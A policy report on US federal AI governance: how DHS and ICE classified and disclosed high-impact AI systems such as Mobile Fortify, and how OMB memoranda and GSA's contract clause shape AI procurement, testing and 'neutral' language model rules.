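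A few weeks earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had concluded, after convening a panel of experts, that OMB's 2025 guidance itself did not fully address the main privacy risks of AI, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, shows how the rules work when an agency accepts the high-impact label. Agents use the app to identify people in the field from their faces or fingerprints. It draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). OMB presumes that biometric identification by law enforcement is high-impact, and DHS classified the app that way.

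ICE began using the app in May 2025, a month after OMB issued M-25-21. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported from the January 2026 inventory that ICE still had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. ICE also had no completed monitoring plan, no fail-safe, and no way for a person to contest a result. In a letter that EPIC (2025) published in November, a coalition had objected that ICE had done no privacy impact assessment specifically for the app.

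According to MeriTalk, DHS wrote in the inventory that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app and does not own them. Someone else may have tested them, but M-25-21, like its predecessor, requires an agency that can't access a model to test it another way.

M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI, but it also gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document the practices. ICE could argue that it had until then, but after that date it needed to have completed the practices, obtained a waiver or stopped using the app. DHS posted no update in April. It waited until July, when it generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact uses. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Anex-Ries said "we should all have pretty big questions" about what had happened in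 between. In April, DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

Disclosure at least made these gaps visible. GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in October, in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can fill in every required field and still report that its safeguards are "in progress."

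### Systems that lose the label

DHS disclosed much less about systems it decided were not high-impact. Of the 238 uses in its January inventory, DHS classified 55 as high-impact and another 49 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. Those 49 are close to half of all such determinations in the government-wide inventory.

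One of the 49 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. ICE uses it to map potential deportation targets in an area. DHS reasoned that the tool's outputs are only address data and do not serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. That is plausible for decisions about whether to deport someone, but much less so for decisions about where to send agents.

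In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Emily Froude (2026), a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, makes the same argument about border surveillance towers. She points out that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the towers' alerts determine where they go. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. M-25-21 gives each side some support. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. But under the main text a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight," so human involvement alone does not decide whether the towers qualify.

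In July DHS removed more labels and some of the accompanying information. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason, and erased the risk-management entries it had already completed. Tom Bowman, a policy counsel at CDT, told FedScoop that the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." ICE moved a license plate tool, in use since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries too. If the tool qualifies as a pilot, ICE no longer has to apply the full set of practices to it, but the agency did not explain how a system already in use had become a pilot.

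Bowman also found improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, and ICE fully described a translation tool used in immigration interviews, although the tool had been running for a year before its use was disclosed in the public inventory.

Hiring is also on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. In January 2026 ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score applicants, and classified the tool as high-impact. According to FedScoop, the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review were all unfinished when the inventory came out that month. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but it is unclear whether this was the same tool. ICE had retired the GPT-4 tool by July, but it is not publicly known whether the safeguards contributed to that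 decision.

### A new waiver at DHS

DHS has since given its Chief AI Officer a broader power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. Bowman objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He noted that waivers never expire and need no review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public.

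A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy." Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told Wilkinson that this still left an enormous loophole. The condition should limit waivers of OMB's minimum practices, because M-25-21 is government-wide policy and the officer would still need one of its two grounds and have to publish a summary. The condition gives less protection to DHS's own prohibitions. One of them bars improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. M-25-21 does not ban this, so OMB's reporting rules for waivers would not apply if the officer waived the DHS prohibition.

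The prohibition could soon matter in practice. In September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud in advance. ICE told Wilkinson that it would assess whether any AI the contractor used complied with the directive.

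## What does CDT want agencies to demand when they buy AI?

CDT wants agencies to buy an AI system only after the vendor has shown that it works, and to keep checking it throughout the contract. OMB's 2025 procurement memorandum, M-25-22, requires much of the testing CDT asked for but does less about systems that change after the sale. CDT has also opposed the newer federal demand that language models be ideologically neutral.

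### Why AI is hard to buy

In federal purchasing, an agency publishes its criteria, compares bids, picks a winner, and formally accepts a product that meets the specification. In its December 2023 comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that this competition at the start is not enough for AI, because an agency cannot fully evaluate a system until it is in use. A fraud detection model may score well on the vendor's data and then perform badly on the agency's claimants.

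An AI system can also get worse after the agency has accepted it. Unlike a payroll program, which usually keeps working once it passes its tests, an AI system can start to fail with no change to its code because the people or documents it handles no longer resemble its training data. Engineers call this drift. Retraining can correct it but can also change how the system performs in other ways. CDT pointed out that federal contracts typically run for five years, and that agencies have an incentive to spend too little on monitoring and improvement once a system is running.

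The comments previewed a CDT report called "How to Not Buy Magic." The published version is almost certainly *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* by Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024), which contains a passage the comments quote from the unfinished report. The report put federal spending on AI contracts at more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 and found that too few officials had the time or expertise to oversee AI vendors, so agencies relied on vendors even to decide how to measure quality.

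An agency can in theory drop a poor vendor by not extending the contract, but ending a contract early carries political and legal risks and may interrupt a public service. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues therefore expected some agencies to put up with a bad system.

### Before the contract

Suppose the education agency from the earlier example wants to buy its student aid software. CDT would have the agency start by sending vendors a questionnaire, adapted from a template published by OMB. Vendors would explain how they measure accuracy and unequal outcomes, where their training data came from, how they protect personal data, and how they handle complaints. The agency could compare the answers before writing its request for proposals, and vendors would learn what the government expected of them.

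A questionnaire collects only what vendors claim about themselves, so CDT also wanted agencies to test systems before awarding a contract. Agencies already had the authority to do this, but many did not use it. In its April 2024 response to OMB's request for information, CDT (2024) listed the test evidence a vendor should provide:

- A definition of each quality tested and an explanation of how the vendor measured it. To test privacy, for example, a vendor could give a language model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a passage from its training data and report how often the model reproduces the rest.
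- Results broken down by factors such as race, gender and disability. A vendor without that data should explain what else it did to ensure equal performance.
- The input, output and score for every test item. Some items in standard tests measure very little: one bias benchmark checks whether a model thinks a civil servant is likelier to be a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart.
- An interface where the agency can try its own cases, which makes it harder for a vendor to show only its best examples.

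CDT thought vendors could better assess their own training data, but left much of the remaining evaluation to agencies, which know how they will use the system. It also suggested hiring independent auditors under a separate contract. One precedent is FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, in which each vendor pays an outside assessor to check it. Similar checks for AI would be more reliable than self-certification, but their cost would burden small firms most, and CDT also wanted agencies to attract those firms.

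The next step is a lawyer's sign-off, which the 2023 comments proposed for any contract for a rights- or safety-impacting use and the 2024 report extended to every contract involving AI. Lawyers would check compliance with civil rights and privacy law. They would also look for intellectual property terms that could stop the agency from testing or explaining the system, because some vendors had used trade secret claims to block outside testing. The narrower 2023 version looks more workable, since CDT itself found that agencies lacked expert staff.

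### During the contract

Every expert interviewed for CDT's report doubted that agencies were seriously planning to monitor AI after awarding a contract. CDT wanted contracts to require regular performance reports and audits, and to include terms from the start for retraining. If a vendor changed the model, or the model's performance suggested an unintended change, the agency would use the existing formal procedures for modifying a contract. CDT also drafted a clause for vendors that had never audited their product for bias. They would have to do so within a fixed period after winning the contract, and correct any problems by a second deadline.

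Redress means giving people a way to get errors corrected. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found no consistent practice on whether the agency or the vendor was responsible for it. If facial recognition fails to verify someone's identity, for instance, somebody has to staff a contact center where that person can finish the process. CDT wanted agencies to decide early in the purchase who would handle such work. It expected vendors to make reasonable efforts to fix errors that had caused harm, but its April 2024 filing proposed no rule on who should compensate the people affected.

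The filing was more specific about data, adapting contract terms from CDT's guide for schools buying mental health technology. A vendor could use agency data only to provide the service, would have to certify that it had deleted records on request, and would have to hold its subcontractors to the same terms.

To increase competition, CDT advised agencies not to specify a minimum model size when a smaller model could do the job. It also wanted them to favor bidders that brought in independent partners, sometimes even when another bid was cheaper.

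### From M-24-18 to M-25-22

The Biden administration's procurement memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), tied purchases to the safeguards in M-24-10. It gave agencies until November 1, 2024, to identify their contracts for rights- or safety-impacting AI, and until December 1 to bring them into compliance. For other AI, it applied to solicitations issued from about March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum's date. OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, so those provisions had less than two weeks to affect new purchases.

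The White House blamed the slow adoption of AI partly on "outdated procurement processes." *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), which replaced M-24-18, also applies only after a 180-day delay. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and existing contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. Because it rescinded M-24-18 immediately, neither memorandum's contract terms seem to have applied to new solicitations for nearly six months. An existing contract can keep its old terms until the agency extends it, although the agency must still apply M-25-21's minimum practices to any high-impact use.

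M-25-22's testing rules are close to what CDT wanted. Agencies must test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate bids. For independent evaluations, they must choose the data themselves, and it must resemble the data in real use. The vendor should not have access to this data, so that it can't tune the system to the test. Contracts must also let the agency monitor the system regularly, for example every quarter. A vendor may do the evaluation itself, but the agency must supervise closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to check, if practicable.

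Vought also strongly encouraged performance-based contracts, in which the agency describes the outcome it wants and may negotiate the measures of success with the vendor. CDT's report had warned that agencies using this approach often let contractors propose their own measures. Agencies can reduce that risk by testing with data the vendor cannot see, if they have staff who can design a good test.

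M-25-22 is weaker on CDT's central concern, which is changes to an AI system after the contract is awarded. Vought encouraged but did not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. He told agencies only to consider asking for notice of new features. He listed legal and civil rights staff among those who might join a purchasing team, but did not require a lawyer's approval. He also did not decide who must pay for redress.

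A contract for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with the minimum practices. Where practicable, the solicitation must also disclose that a high-impact use is planned or reasonably likely. The education agency would have to tell bidders what documentation it needed, including enough information to complete its impact assessment.

The terms on data and competition are stronger. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data, or the system's outputs, to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. They must also address vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. Possible protections include data and models the agency can move to another supplier, clear pricing, and rights to code produced under the contract.

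M-25-22 also makes it policy to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States," which CDT did not request in its 2024 filing. Vought set no quota and did not define how much of a product must be American. Depending on how agencies apply the preference, it could reduce the competition that the rest of the memorandum is meant to increase.

Both memoranda exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, because the Advancing American AI Act excludes them. CDT's report had criticized a similar exemption in President Trump's 2020 executive order, arguing that it left out many applications agencies may use. OMB could not change the statute, but it narrowed the exclusion's effect by telling agencies to count a product as covered if AI is its main purpose.

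Vought directed the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many government-wide contracts, to build a shared collection of sample clauses and other purchasing tools. Only executive branch agencies can see the collection, so groups like CDT cannot check which terms it recommends. A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) still concluded that agencies should collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases.

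### M-26-04 and neutral language models

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) adds requirements for large language models, based on two principles from an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle prohibits a model from manipulating answers to favor an ideology, and prohibits its developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

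The administration's reason is that the government needs reliable answers free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas." The concern about hidden judgments is reasonable, because an official who asks a model to summarize a policy dispute may not notice that its developer has slanted the summary.

Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a summary of the model, system or data. The summary often covers training, risks and test scores. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests that use paired questions on political topics. They should make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

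Vought's memorandum sets no minimum score for neutrality. This makes it easier to comply with but leaves each agency to decide what neutrality means. In an August 2025 analysis by Amy Winecoff and Chinmay Deshpande, CDT had argued that no one can technically define or measure ideological neutrality. Paired questions can show whether a model treats two parties differently, but not whether the difference is unfair, since the facts about the parties may differ.

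CDT's position is consistent with its demand for bias testing. To compare a system's error rates for different groups of aid applicants, an agency needs to know which decisions were wrong, and it can often find out by checking them against the eligibility rules. Many political questions have no agreed answer that an agency could check a system's output against.

### The General Services Administration's clause

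GSA has since written a standard contract clause on AI, and it circulated a first version in early 2026. In comments that April, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) supported the draft's privacy protections but objected to most of its other main provisions. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose," and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Yet it said vendors would not have to retrain their models. The groups pointed out that safety training is one reason models refuse harmful requests, so it was unclear how a vendor could comply.

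They also objected to strict limits on vendor staff viewing government data, because staff may need to see some of it to notice that a system is failing. CDT had asked for tight data controls in 2024, but it also wanted vendors to monitor their systems for harm.

The groups saw the draft as part of a wider effort to use federal contracts for political pressure. President Trump had recently told agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In their letter, the groups said legal safeguards had not kept up with AI, citing a March 2026 piece by Samir Jain and two colleagues about CDT's support for Anthropic in court.

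GSA published a revised draft on June 17 that covers only large language models. According to PubKGroup (2026), it would give the government ownership of its data and of custom developments, ban vendors from training models on government data, and require them to report incidents within 72 hours. Vendors would also have to give advance notice of material changes and pass relevant duties on to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that GSA would now have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating the contract for cause.

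CDT commented again on August 3, with EPIC, EFF and Upturn. EPIC (2026) reported that the groups welcomed the new data protections and the removal of the "all lawful purposes" provision. They still wanted GSA to drop the unbiased AI principles. Under the draft, the government could judge compliance using its own benchmarks, and a vendor that failed could lose its contract and have to pay for the system's removal. The groups feared that an administration could use this power to push developers toward its own politics. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that some large vendors, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also disliked the principles.

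GSA issued the final clause around October 1 as a deviation, which lets it depart from the standard acquisition rules before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause incorporated some public comments and was available for immediate use, while Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave October 19 as the effective date.

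The final clause gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the successor model, and the ability to run its own tests, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post advising private companies to copy the arrangement. These terms address the problem CDT raised in 2023 and go further than M-25-22, which only encouraged agencies to ask for such protections. But if the final clause still covers only large language models, as the June draft did, it would not help the education agency with a conventional statistical model that scores aid applications.
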